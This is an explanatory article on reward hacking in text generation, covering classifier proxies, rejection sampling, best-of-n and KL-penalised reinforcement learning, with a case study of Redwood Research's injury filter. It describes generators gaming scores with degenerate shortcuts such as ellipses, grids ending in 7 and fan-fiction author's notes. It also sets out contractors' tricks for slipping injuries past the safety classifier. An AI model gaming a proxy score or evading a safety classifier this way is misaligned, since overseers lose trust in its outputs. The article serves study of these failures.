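# Degenerate shortcuts in text generation: how a model can satisfy a classifier without meeting the goal

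## Scoring generated text with a classifier

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, and without further steering it reproduces both the good and bad patterns in its training data. Designers who want only some of that text, such as stories in which nobody gets hurt, often add a second model, the *classifier*, to score each output. They then keep the outputs with good scores, or train the first model, the *generator*, to produce more of them.

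The arrangement works only as far as the score tracks the designers' *goal*, which is everything they want from the text, including the parts nobody wrote down. The score is a *proxy* that stands in for the goal during filtering or training. For a story system, the goal might be "continue this story well, without injuries", and the proxy might be an estimated probability that the text contains an injury. A generator can get an excellent score on that proxy with text that contains no injury but hardly continues the story. A *degenerate shortcut* is one simple kind of text that scores well across many different prompts without meeting the goal.

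### From labelled text to a score

A classifier is trained on texts that people have labelled, for example as injury or no injury, or spam or not spam. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the usual method, supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a set of numerical weights until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. In the book's worked example, a classifier scores a film review. It multiplies the number of positive words by 2.5 and the number of negative words by −5.0, weights four other features in the same way, and adds everything up to get z = 0.833. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70, which the designer reads as a 70% probability that the review is favourable.

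Larger classifiers learn their own features instead of using a hand-made list. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) further trained an existing language model on story snippets that contractors had marked as injurious or not. As in the film review example, the weights record which features of a text went with which label, but the data doesn't include people's reasons for choosing the labels.

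A filter uses a cut-off, called the *threshold*, to turn a classifier's score into a yes or a no. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an introductory course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder, and at 0.95 only the first does. The textbook default is 0.5, but the sensible value depends on which mistake is worse. Ziegler and colleagues cared far more about letting an injury through than about losing a harmless sentence, so they discarded any continuation that scored above roughly 0.002, which also removed about a quarter of the harmless text.

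A false positive is a text that the classifier wrongly puts in the class it tests for, so what the term means in practice depends on that class. In an injury filter, a false positive is a harmless story that the filter discards. In a classifier that tests for success, it is a failure that passes as a success, which is the more harmful error in training. The score is the classifier's estimate, and a score of 0.02 means that two in a hundred such texts contain an injury only if someone has checked the classifier on similar texts.

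Human judgement would almost always be a better measure, but it is too expensive to use on every output. By Ziegler and colleagues' rough figures, a project might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but not hundreds of millions after release. Handwritten rules cost little but fail easily. A ban on "blood" and "wound" would allow a story in which a child falls down a well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that human preferences are also noisy and hard to observe. Qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define simply. Designers therefore pay for a limited number of human labels and use a model to extend them to everything else. Many current systems use a general-purpose language model as the grader (an LLM judge), which further reduces the need for human labels but is still a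 proxy for the goal.

### Three ways a score acts on a generator

In *rejection sampling*, the generator writes a text and the classifier scores it. If the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the system discards the text and the generator tries again until one passes. In Ziegler and colleagues' system, the classifier rejected 50–60% of the proposed continuations, and the evaluators counted a loss if none of 100 attempts passed.

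In *best-of-n*, the generator writes n texts for the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the best score. There is no threshold, so the system always returns a text, even when all n are poor. A larger n makes the choice more selective.

*Reinforcement learning* uses the score as a reward. The generator, usually called the *policy* in this setting, writes a batch of texts. The classifier scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make texts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

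Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights, whereas rejection sampling and best-of-n only select which of its texts a reader sees. Selection can't return a text that the generator never writes, but it can make a rare kind of text common among those selected. If the designers remove the classifier, the original mixture of texts returns under selection, but habits learned through reinforcement learning stay in the model.

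A second difference affects how far the score can be trusted. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm keeps updating the generator, so the generator's output keeps shifting, as Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. A classifier that did well on a fixed set of test examples may soon be scoring texts unlike any in that set. To limit how far the generator moves from the starting model, designers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, measured by KL divergence (how far one distribution over texts has moved from another). Even so, reinforcement learning typically moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

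### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal treatment. Write J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J<sub>true</sub>(π) for the average reward it would earn if someone could measure the goal directly. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

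J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′).

In words, a change from π to π′ raises the score and makes the result worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1, and a robot that cleans only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, but the conditions are strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is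 useless as a guide.

That theorem is about what could happen along some path of training. It doesn't imply that a particular trained model will be bad, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes. The practical worry is that training often takes the bad path. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes how a proxy that agrees well with the goal at first can lose that agreement under optimisation, so much that the trained policy earns less true reward than the initial policy.

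Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure. A model that hacks its reward does improve by the proxy measure, but that measure was wrong for the purpose from the start, and the model may go on scoring well by it even on prompts it was not trained on.

The problem appeared in robotics before it appeared in language models. Researchers trained classifiers on images of finished tasks and used the output as a reward, because it is easier to train a classifier to recognise a well-placed book than to program a test for one. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier reports of policies exploiting such classifiers by reaching situations outside the training data that the classifier wrongly scored as successes. In the paper's own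 trials on a real robot arm, a plain classifier reward produced no successes on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and shelving a book.

### What makes a shortcut degenerate

Some reward hacking is intricate and fits a single situation. A degenerate shortcut is crude, and it works nearly everywhere. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model against a learned score for each word. An ellipsis always scored close to the maximum, and as training went on the share of translations containing one rose above three quarters. The ellipsis had little to do with what the Chinese sentences said. (Wang and colleagues use the phrase "degenerate shortcuts" a little more narrowly, for faulty reasoning that a check on the final answer can't tell from sound reasoning.)

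Ordinary mistakes depend on the details of the prompt. A generator may lose track of who is holding the lantern, or a classifier may misread one odd sentence and miss an injury. The next prompt brings a different mistake, so selection and training cannot consistently favour any one of them. A shortcut, however, has a recognisable form that recurs across unrelated prompts and scores well each time, so best-of-n selects it repeatedly and reinforcement learning makes it more frequent. A single bad output is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but it becomes strong evidence if it recurs under fifty different prompts.

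A shortcut also differs from an adversarial example, which is a text that someone builds on purpose to fool a classifier. Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors to write such texts. They typed stories into a web page that showed the classifier's score, and submitted a story when it scored below 0.05 but they believed somebody in it was hurt. Without special tools, they took about 20 minutes on average to find an example that fooled the first version of the classifier. The generator might never write such a text by itself. A shortcut comes from the generator's own tendencies, through selection or training, and can appear without an attacker or anyone knowing about the weakness. Contractors looking for hidden injuries may also miss it, because a shortcut needn't contain an injury.

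### Omission and error

A bad text can get a good score in two ways. In an *omission*, the classifier correctly measures the property it is meant to measure, but that property leaves out part of the goal. In an *error*, the classifier measures the property incorrectly, for example by relying on a cue that only correlates with it.

Suppose the goal is to continue a story well and without injuries, and a classifier estimates the probability that a continuation contains an injury. In an invented prompt, two climbers reach a ridge as their rope begins to fray. The generator writes, "Mountains are beautiful in spring, and many families enjoy visiting them." The classifier gives this a probability of 0.001, which is correct because nobody gets hurt. But the sentence is useless as a continuation, and the score doesn't measure that.

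Suppose the generator writes, "The rope took two of Anna's fingers with it, and they laughed all the way down." The classifier also gives this sentence 0.001, because laughter in its training examples almost always appeared in harmless scenes. That score is wrong, since Anna has lost two fingers. Either sentence could become a degenerate shortcut if the generator repeated the pattern, adding a line of tourist brochure after any tense scene or a burst of laughter after any accident.

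The attic-only reward for Skalse and colleagues' robot is a case of omission, since it measures the attic accurately but covers nothing else. The clearest demonstration of error is a Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, who treated each grid as a text to complete. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells and fills in the rest. They trained a classifier on a million labelled grids to judge whether a finished grid was valid. Among these they planted 500 invalid grids labelled "valid", all ending in the digit 7, and made sure no other grid ended in 7. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out examples, but it also accepted as valid all of 1,000 randomly sampled invalid grids that ended in 7.

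Reinforcement learning against that classifier soon led the generator to end about 85% of its grids in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while the share of valid grids stayed under 15%. A generator trained to imitate the positive examples, including the planted ones, got 74.7% right. The classifier's high test accuracy was real, but grids ending in 7 were a tiny part of the test set and most of the generator's output.

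A reward model can generalise wrongly even when every label in its training data is correct, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental difficulty. Pang and colleagues showed this in a second Sudoku experiment. The labels were accurate, but nearly all the invalid grids in the sample repeated a digit among the last nine numbers. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on its test set and gave high scores to grids without such a repeat. The generator avoided repeats there, and 92.8% of the grids it produced without one were invalid.

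Whether a failure counts as an omission or an error depends on the question the classifier was meant to answer, which should be in the instructions to the people who labelled the data. The line about mountains in spring is an omission if they marked sentences for injury, but its high score would be an error if they had marked whether each sentence was an acceptable next line of the story. People who re-read the accepted stories and ask again whether anyone gets hurt will catch the injury to Anna's fingers, but they won't catch the line about mountains, because the classifier was right that it describes no injury.

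## The author's note in Redwood Research's fan-fiction project

In August 2021 Redwood Research began work on a story generator that would never describe anyone getting hurt. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) set out the plan that September, and Ziegler and colleagues published the results in 2022. Redwood chose injuries as an arbitrary stand-in for the catastrophic behaviour that a future AI system must never show, because untrained people could recognise them and small models could handle the task. The generator never received an instruction about injuries and learned nothing from the filter, although one sentence of the system's output, a fan-fiction author's note, later became a well-known example of a model finding a way round its instructions.

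### The task and the two models

The system received three sentences from a story and had to add one more without introducing a new injury or making an existing one worse. The stories came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs publish fiction about characters from existing books, films and games.

The generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood fine-tuned (trained further) on the archive. The researchers took the files in alphabetical order and stopped early, so most of the training text was about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. According to Shlegeris, the generator produced "Alex" about 70% of the time when prompted for the narrator's name.

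Fan-fiction writers often interrupt their stories to address readers in a note marked "A/N", for "author's note". When Redwood took excerpts from the archive for prompts, it cut most of this material with simple rules, one of which matched "a/n". It did not clean the generator's training text, so the generator presumably learned to write author's notes along with the stories.

The classifier, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, read the prompt and the continuation together. Ziegler and colleagues trained the first version on 166,210 labelled excerpts with continuations by the generator. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the researchers used hand-made rules to search for violent scenes. One rule picked out text that contained "sliced" and a weapon such as "sword" but no food word such as "bread". Even so, only about 10% of the training examples contained an injury.

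More than 100 people labelled the data, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Labellers answered yes, no or unsure to the question "Was there an injury in the completion?" An injury had to be at least bad enough to leave a bruise or a cut, and it had to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death also counted. A long document covered unusual cases, such as counting harm to a vampire as an injury but not harm to a zombie. The form had no question about whether the sentence continued the story.

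### The nuclear-bomb prompt

Scott Alexander described the project in his late 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* In one example, a plane drops a nuclear bomb. The generator proposed possible next sentences, and the classifier scored each one against a threshold of 0.8%.

A sentence in which the plane blew apart and threw up a wave of radioactive debris got a very high score. Another, in which the bomb was due to go off in exactly 20 seconds, scored fairly low, but still above the threshold for rejection. A third, which also failed, was a garbled version of the disclaimer that fan-fiction writers often put at the top of a story, in which the writer claimed to own the nuclear weapons. The only sentence that passed was an author's note: "So, this is my first time writing a fan fiction."

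The generator did not learn anything at this stage. Ziegler and colleagues call it a fixed language model, and Ziegler, the lead author, says in a podcast interview that the team did not fine-tune it against the classifier and only filtered its output by rejection sampling (Filan, 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). Alexander's comment that the model "seems to have discovered" that author's notes are the least violent genre and had started to use them as a workaround wrongly implies that it had learned.

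The generator's training text contained many author's notes, so it had some chance of writing one after any scene. In this case it wrote one, and the classifier rejected every other candidate on the list. A note reaches the reader if the generator writes it before any other acceptable sentence, which can easily happen when acceptable sentences are rare.

The original plan did include a stage at which the generator could have picked up the habit. Shlegeris described two steps, starting with the filter. Because repeated sampling is slow, the second step was to train a single generator to write safe text directly, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward. He expected progress on this step to be much easier to measure, since checking a text with a classifier costs far less than asking a person, but every author's note would have counted as a success by that measure.

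Redwood looked into this second step but dropped it because it decided the step would mainly save computing time. Ziegler and colleagues mention it only as an option for anyone who finds rejection sampling too slow, and they report no results from it. They did use reinforcement learning to try to generate adversarial examples automatically, by rewarding a language model for writing texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The texts had little variety, and often the mistaken classifier had only flagged something harmless. It is therefore unknown whether a generator trained against the injury classifier would have produced author's notes, although it seems likely.

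### A correct score for a useless sentence

By the labellers' definition, the classifier was right about the note, because nobody gets hurt in a sentence about writing one's first fan fiction. The sentence is useless because it abandons a scene in which a bomb is falling, and neither the labels nor the threshold reflected that. This is a case of omission, so a more accurate injury classifier would also have accepted the note.

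But the classifier was wrong about some of the alternatives to the note. One sentence said a bomb would go off in 20 seconds, which was harmless under the labelling rules because nobody had been injured yet. Alexander also typed in a continuation where a friendly wizard makes the bomb disappear. It's silly, but it continues the story and nobody gets hurt. The classifier gave it a score of 47.69%, nearly sixty times the threshold. Redwood had deliberately accepted such false positives. In this scene they removed the real continuations, and the omission let the note through.

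One note under one prompt is too little to tell how often the system produced this kind of text. Author's notes did not get the system past the classifier in every violent scene. In a final test on 5,000 prompts, Ziegler and colleagues found 13 for which the last version of the classifier rejected all 100 attempts. Most of these prompts break off amid injury, illness or death. If the generator had followed each of them with a note the classifier accepted 3% of the time, 100 attempts would have included at least one such note about 95% of the time, so the true rate on those 13 prompts was probably below 3%.

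### The separate test of quality

Redwood had foreseen that a filter could make the stories worse. Shlegeris required that people comparing a filtered continuation with an unfiltered one prefer the filtered one at least about half the time. Ziegler told Filan that without a test like this, a classifier could achieve perfect safety by calling everything unsafe. Surge AI, which supplied many of the labellers, wrote that it was separately checking whether the filter degraded the text.

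Ziegler and colleagues defined quality as the share of comparisons that the filtered text won, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% meant no change. As a shortcut during development, they set each classifier's threshold so that the KL divergence between filtered and unfiltered output was 0.5 nats, because an early test had found no significant loss of quality at that level. For a filter that only discards texts, the divergence on a single prompt is −ln p, where p is the share of continuations it accepts, so 0.5 nats corresponds to accepting about 61%.

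For the final experiments, the researchers used human judgements directly. Contractors compared between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered continuations for each prompt. The researchers could reuse these comparisons to calculate how any threshold would affect quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for quality stayed above 48%, which was between 0.17% and 0.21%, depending on the classifier.

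A new comparison on the 5,000 prompts confirmed the choice, with an average quality of 49.4% for the last version of the classifier. In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that they could reject a third of the generator's proposals with a negligible effect on quality. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022, Ziegler and colleagues put the share at about a quarter of randomly drawn continuations.

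### What the average can hide

These quality figures are averages over random excerpts, and most fan fiction is not about fighting. Shlegeris estimated that under 1% of random excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. In 2021 he pointed out that a test on such a sample would mostly measure whether the filtered system does as well as the unfiltered one where that is extremely easy. He suggested instead using only excerpts that the original author had continued with an injury. The published quality scores come from random excerpts, so what follows about violent ones is inference.

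Suppose that 1% of prompts are violent, and that on every one of them the filter returns something like an author's note, which loses every comparison. On the other 99% it changes nothing. The average quality is then

0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 0% = 49.5%.

The measured value was 49.4% ± 0.67 points, so total failure on the violent prompts would not have stood out. Even if the filter lost every comparison on 4% of prompts, the average would be 48%, the minimum the researchers had set for the lower end of their interval.

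The scoring rules also diluted the effect. When the unfiltered continuation passed the threshold too, the researchers recorded a tie without asking anyone to compare the texts, which was reasonable because the two could just as well have swapped places. The filter rejected only about a quarter of random continuations, so roughly three comparisons in four must have been ties of this kind. An overall score of 49.4% therefore works out at about 47.6% in the remaining quarter, which is still a mild loss but about four times as far below 50% as the overall score.

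The classifier was also stricter on some prompts than on others. If it had been equally strict on all of them, it would have rejected the same share of continuations during repeated sampling as in a single random draw. It rejected a higher share, 50–60%, so a minority of prompts must have accounted for a large part of the attempts. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that for some prompts in the test data, the classifier accepted only one continuation in 100. The KL divergence on such a prompt is 4.6 nats, which a low average over thousands of prompts can hide. An odd sentence is most likely to appear on these prompts, and the nuclear-bomb scene seems to have come from one.

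The average doesn't show whether quality collapsed on violent prompts. The filter may usually have found a good continuation, such as a hero ducking just in time. The average also covers only one sentence at a time, which Ziegler described to Filan as perhaps "easy mode" compared with writing a whole story. He expected a story built sentence by sentence under the filter to become rather boring.

### The errors that testers found

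The contractors who attacked the classifier looked for descriptions of injuries that it would score as safe. Surge AI reports that euphemisms, double negatives and other basic tricks failed, so its testers had to be more inventive. In one method, they explained that something had to happen to prevent an injury, then mentioned that it hadn't happened. In another, they described a wound in poetic language that the classifier did not associate with violence.

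Redwood also built them a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Alexander describes several of the resulting texts, which open with a calm, romantic scene, mention a brief but unmistakable injury, and then continue in an unrelated style, such as spam written for search engines. Their scores were between 0.03% and 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict thresholds in the paper. Alexander guesses that the unrelated material gave the classifier ways to categorise the text as something other than a violent scene.

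Adversarial training is a way to correct these errors. Each successful attack gives the researchers a text whose label contradicts its score, which they can add to the training data. The author's note wouldn't give them such a text, since its label and score agree. They also can't tell from the note whether the classifier had learned to recognise injuries or only action scenes, since the note would get a low score either way.

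### The results and Redwood's later view of them

Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds of adversarial training. They added 1,492 examples contractors wrote by hand, then 12,514 paraphrases by the larger language model GPT-3, and finally 4,904 examples contractors made with the rewriting tool. Each time, they removed an equal number of ordinary examples so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

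The largest gain came before any of this. Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations introduced an injury. With the first classifier and a strict threshold, the estimated rate was about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. For this estimate, Ziegler and colleagues gave more weight to prompts on which the classifier accepted few continuations, because the system keeps sampling until it has an answer for those prompts too. The estimate is rough because it depends on only two missed injuries out of 2,447, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%.

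The table compares the first classifier with the one that had been through all three rounds, using the figures of Ziegler and colleagues.

| Measure | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated injury rate after filtering | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Injuries missed in the test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average quality (50% = no change) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
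| Prompts with no accepted continuation | 4 of 5,000 | 13 of 5,000 |
| Minutes to find an adversarial example, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find an adversarial example, without the tool | 20 | 44 |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference to safety on ordinary text. It doubled the time a contractor needed to fool the classifier, but a contractor with the tool could still do it in under half an hour.

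Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many nines of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on), where each further nine means a tenfold drop in failures. In September Redwood said publicly that its first announcement had been too positive in tone and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved.

The conference paper is also more careful than the first version. The researchers had first reported, from an informal trial, that the tool made one contractor ten times faster. In Ziegler and colleagues' later, larger trial, the time per example against the first classifier fell only from 20 minutes to 13. The first version called it plausible that strict filtering would reduce quality only slightly in most open-ended writing tasks, but the later one leaves that question to future work. It also reports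 that the researchers, using the tool, could still get more blatant injuries past the classifier than the contractors had.

Alexander lists several explanations that Redwood considered for the classifier's failures, and the team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. It had retrained the classifier only four times, so testers could reuse a trick for a long time before it appeared in the training data. The instructions asked testers for the lowest possible score on a text that still counted as injurious, which encouraged borderline cases over blatant ones. Some failures may also have come from a small model's poor understanding of the text, as when it failed to infer that a timer running out meant that a crate had crushed someone's legs. For the next attempt, Ziegler suggested the much simpler task of classifying whether the brackets in a string are balanced, which an ordinary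 program can check exactly.

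## How selecting for a high score changes the kind of text produced

Redwood's filter changed the mix of texts a reader saw without changing the generator. The size of that change depends on how often the generator writes each kind of text and how each kind scores. In an invented example, a generator follows a tense scene with an author's note 2% of the time and continues the story the other 98%. A classifier estimates the probability that nobody gets hurt, so here a high score is good.

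### Rejection sampling

Suppose the generator writes 10,000 continuations, of which 200 are notes and 9,800 are story. A loose threshold accepts 99% of the notes and 60% of the story continuations. That leaves 198 notes and 5,880 story continuations, so notes make up 3.3% of what a reader sees. A strict threshold accepts 90% of the notes and 2% of the story continuations. That leaves 180 notes and 196 story continuations, so the share of notes rises to about 48%.

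In general, if a genre has share q in the generator's output and the classifier accepts a fraction a of it, then

new share = q × a / A,

where A is the overall acceptance rate, the fraction of all outputs that pass. In the example A is 0.6078 for the loose threshold and 0.0376 for the strict one. The strict threshold is harder on notes than the loose one, yet notes become far more common under it, because the result depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. Notes start at odds of 1 to 49 against story. The loose threshold multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.60 = 1.65, and the strict one by 0.90/0.02 = 45.

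The KL divergence for the prompt is −ln A, because a filter multiplies the probability of every accepted text by 1/A. The same relation converted Redwood's 0.5 nats into an acceptance rate of about 61%. Here, the divergence is 0.50 nats for the loose threshold and 3.3 for the strict one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same value and proves that, of all the distributions containing only accepted texts, the filtered one is closest to the original. Filtering keeps the relative probabilities of the accepted texts, so if one acceptable ending was three times as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

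The formula also implies that no genre's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/A, even if the classifier accepts every text in that genre. At 0.5 nats on a given prompt, that factor is 1.65, so a genre with a 2% share can't exceed 3.3%. At 3.3 nats, the factor is about 27. Redwood's 0.5 nats was an average over prompts, so the 1.65 limit didn't necessarily hold for an individual prompt such as a nuclear-bomb scene.

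A large KL divergence doesn't show what kind of change took place. Of the 3.3 nats under the strict threshold, only 1.2 come from the shift between genres. The other 2.1 come mostly from selecting among story continuations, which may be just what the designers wanted.

### Best-of-n

Now suppose the system uses best-of-n, and that every note outscores every piece of story. A reader gets a note unless all n draws are story, so

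share of notes = 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>.

This is 2% for n = 1, 18% for n = 10 and 87% for n = 100. Notes first exceed 50% at n = 35.

Real scores overlap more than this, and when n is large, a genre's highest scores matter more than its average. Suppose one story continuation in a thousand has some oddity that raises its score above that of every note. With n = 100, the system still returns a note about 79% of the time. With n = 10,000, the draws almost always include at least one odd story, so the system returns one of those. The shortcut that dominates at one n can therefore be replaced by another at a larger n, and a test at n = 100 is weak evidence about what happens at n = 10,000.

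Researchers often describe the effect of best-of-n by the expression

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and several later papers gave it as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, the most that selection can do is return the better one every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit.

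Beirami and colleagues also show that the expression is nearly exact when each text is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. This condition usually holds for long passages but can fail for a shortcut. If the 2% of notes were all the same sentence, the true divergence could not exceed −ln 0.02 = 3.9 nats, whereas the expression gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

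In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the training algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average score under π − β × KL(π, π<sub>0</sub>),

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π*(x) = π<sub>0</sub>(x) × exp(score(x)/β) / Z,

where x is a text and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, so that the score of x equals β × (ln π*(x) − ln π<sub>0</sub>(x) + ln Z). Putting this into J cancels the terms in π<sub>0</sub> and leaves

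J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy π. The second penalizes any difference from π* and is zero only when π and π* are identical.

Suppose that in the example every note scores 0.99 and every piece of story scores 0.60. (These scores only happen to match the loose threshold's acceptance rates.) Training multiplies the odds of a note by exp(0.39/β). The share of notes in the best policy is about 3% for β = 1 and 50% for β = 0.1, and halving the penalty from there to β = 0.05 raises it to 98%.

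The turning point is easy to calculate. Notes reach 50% when exp(gap/β) equals the initial odds against them, so

β at the halfway point = score gap / ln(odds against).

With a score gap of 0.39 and odds of 49 to 1, the turning point is 0.100. If notes were ten times rarer, at 0.2%, it would be 0.063. Rarity in the starting model therefore gives little protection here, because the turning point is proportional to the score gap but depends only on the logarithm of the odds.

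The table compares the three methods. The KL values for reinforcement learning are calculated on the assumption that all texts of one genre have the same score.

| Method | Setting | Share of notes | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 2% | 0 |
| Rejection sampling | loose threshold | 3.3% | 0.50 |
| Rejection sampling | strict threshold | 48% | 3.3 |
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 18% | at most 1.4 |
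| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 87% | at most 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | β = 1 | 3% | 0.002 |
| Reinforcement learning | β = 0.1 | 50% | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | β = 0.05 | 98% | 3.7 |

Notes make up about half the output both under the strict threshold and at β = 0.1. But the strict threshold moves the output 3.3 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.3 nats at β = 0.1, because it also discards most of the stories. A policy that wrote nothing but notes would be only 3.9 nats from the starting model.

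Lambert's *Lecture 9* reports that reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n in one set of experiments. The extra divergence doesn't necessarily improve the text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people judged summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward.

The right value of β depends on the scale of the scores and on the starting model. Multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Dymetman calculates β for a reward of 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest. To get 90% acceptable output, β must be 0.23 if 10% of the starting model's output is acceptable, and 0.45 if half of it is. He suggests that designers choose the target percentage and calculate β from it.

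As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy under a graded score concentrates on the highest-scoring texts, which in the example are all notes. If the reward is instead 1 for passing the strict threshold and 0 for failing, all accepted texts score the same, and Dymetman shows that the best policy approaches the filtered distribution, in which 48% of texts are notes. In theory, then, very strong training on a pass-or-fail reward changes the mix of genres no more than filtering does.

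A real network may be unable to represent that filtered distribution. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are valid if the first and last symbols match. He trained a policy that could see only the previous symbol, so it had no access to the first when it chose the third. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The other six valid sequences, which make up about half of the filtered distribution, had practically disappeared. Dymetman presents this as an illustration of what tends to happen in larger models, and says that the general argument is a qualitative prediction, not a proof. But the example suggests that a repetitive text has an advantage even when it scores no higher than other texts, because it is easier to learn.

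### The optimum as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial probability of each possibility (the prior) by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales to give an updated probability (the posterior). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior and exp(score/β) as the evidence, so training approximates the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof and notes that the mathematics was already familiar from work on control problems.

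In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues take the reward to be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The corresponding reward in the story example is the logarithm of the probability that nobody gets hurt. With β = 1, exp(score/β) equals that probability, so the posterior gives notes a weight of 0.02 × 0.99 and story a weight of 0.98 × 0.60. The share of notes is 3.3%, the same as with the loose filter. A filter that accepted each text at random, with a probability equal to its classifier score, would produce the same mixture. With β = 0.1, the probability is raised to the tenth power, as if each text had to pass ten independent checks, and the share of notes rises to 75%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update and a weak one as nearly treating the evidence as certain.

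This makes the author's note much less surprising. The posterior describes what the writer probably wrote, given that nobody gets hurt in the next sentence. When the story is from a fan-fiction archive and a bomb is falling, an author's note is a plausible next sentence. The designers instead wanted to know what a writer would have written if the scene had continued safely.

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the attempt to reach it, and either can fail without the other. The 50% notes at β = 0.1 are a fault in the target, so a better training algorithm or a slow but exact sampling method would come closer to 50%. Rejection sampling also fits this framework, as a way to draw from a posterior without training.

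The Bayesian reading has limits that Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It gives little help in choosing β, and it doesn't explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. It also describes the end point of ideal training, but actual runs stop earlier and use networks that can represent only some distributions. The formulas are more reliable for predicting which way the mix of text will move and which kinds of text are at risk than for predicting the exact percentage after a given number of steps.

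### What happens without the penalty

If β is zero, only the average score counts, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it doesn't depend on a faulty reward. Even if the score matched human preferences perfectly, the best policy would write the same story every time if one story was better than all others. They cite reports of reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation and computer code, among other tasks.

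Korbak and colleagues argue that a translation model's full range of outputs matters even if a translator needs only the best one. The range shows how uncertain the model is, and they note that a model's single most probable output is often poor. The need for variety is clearer in fiction, since few readers want the same story again.

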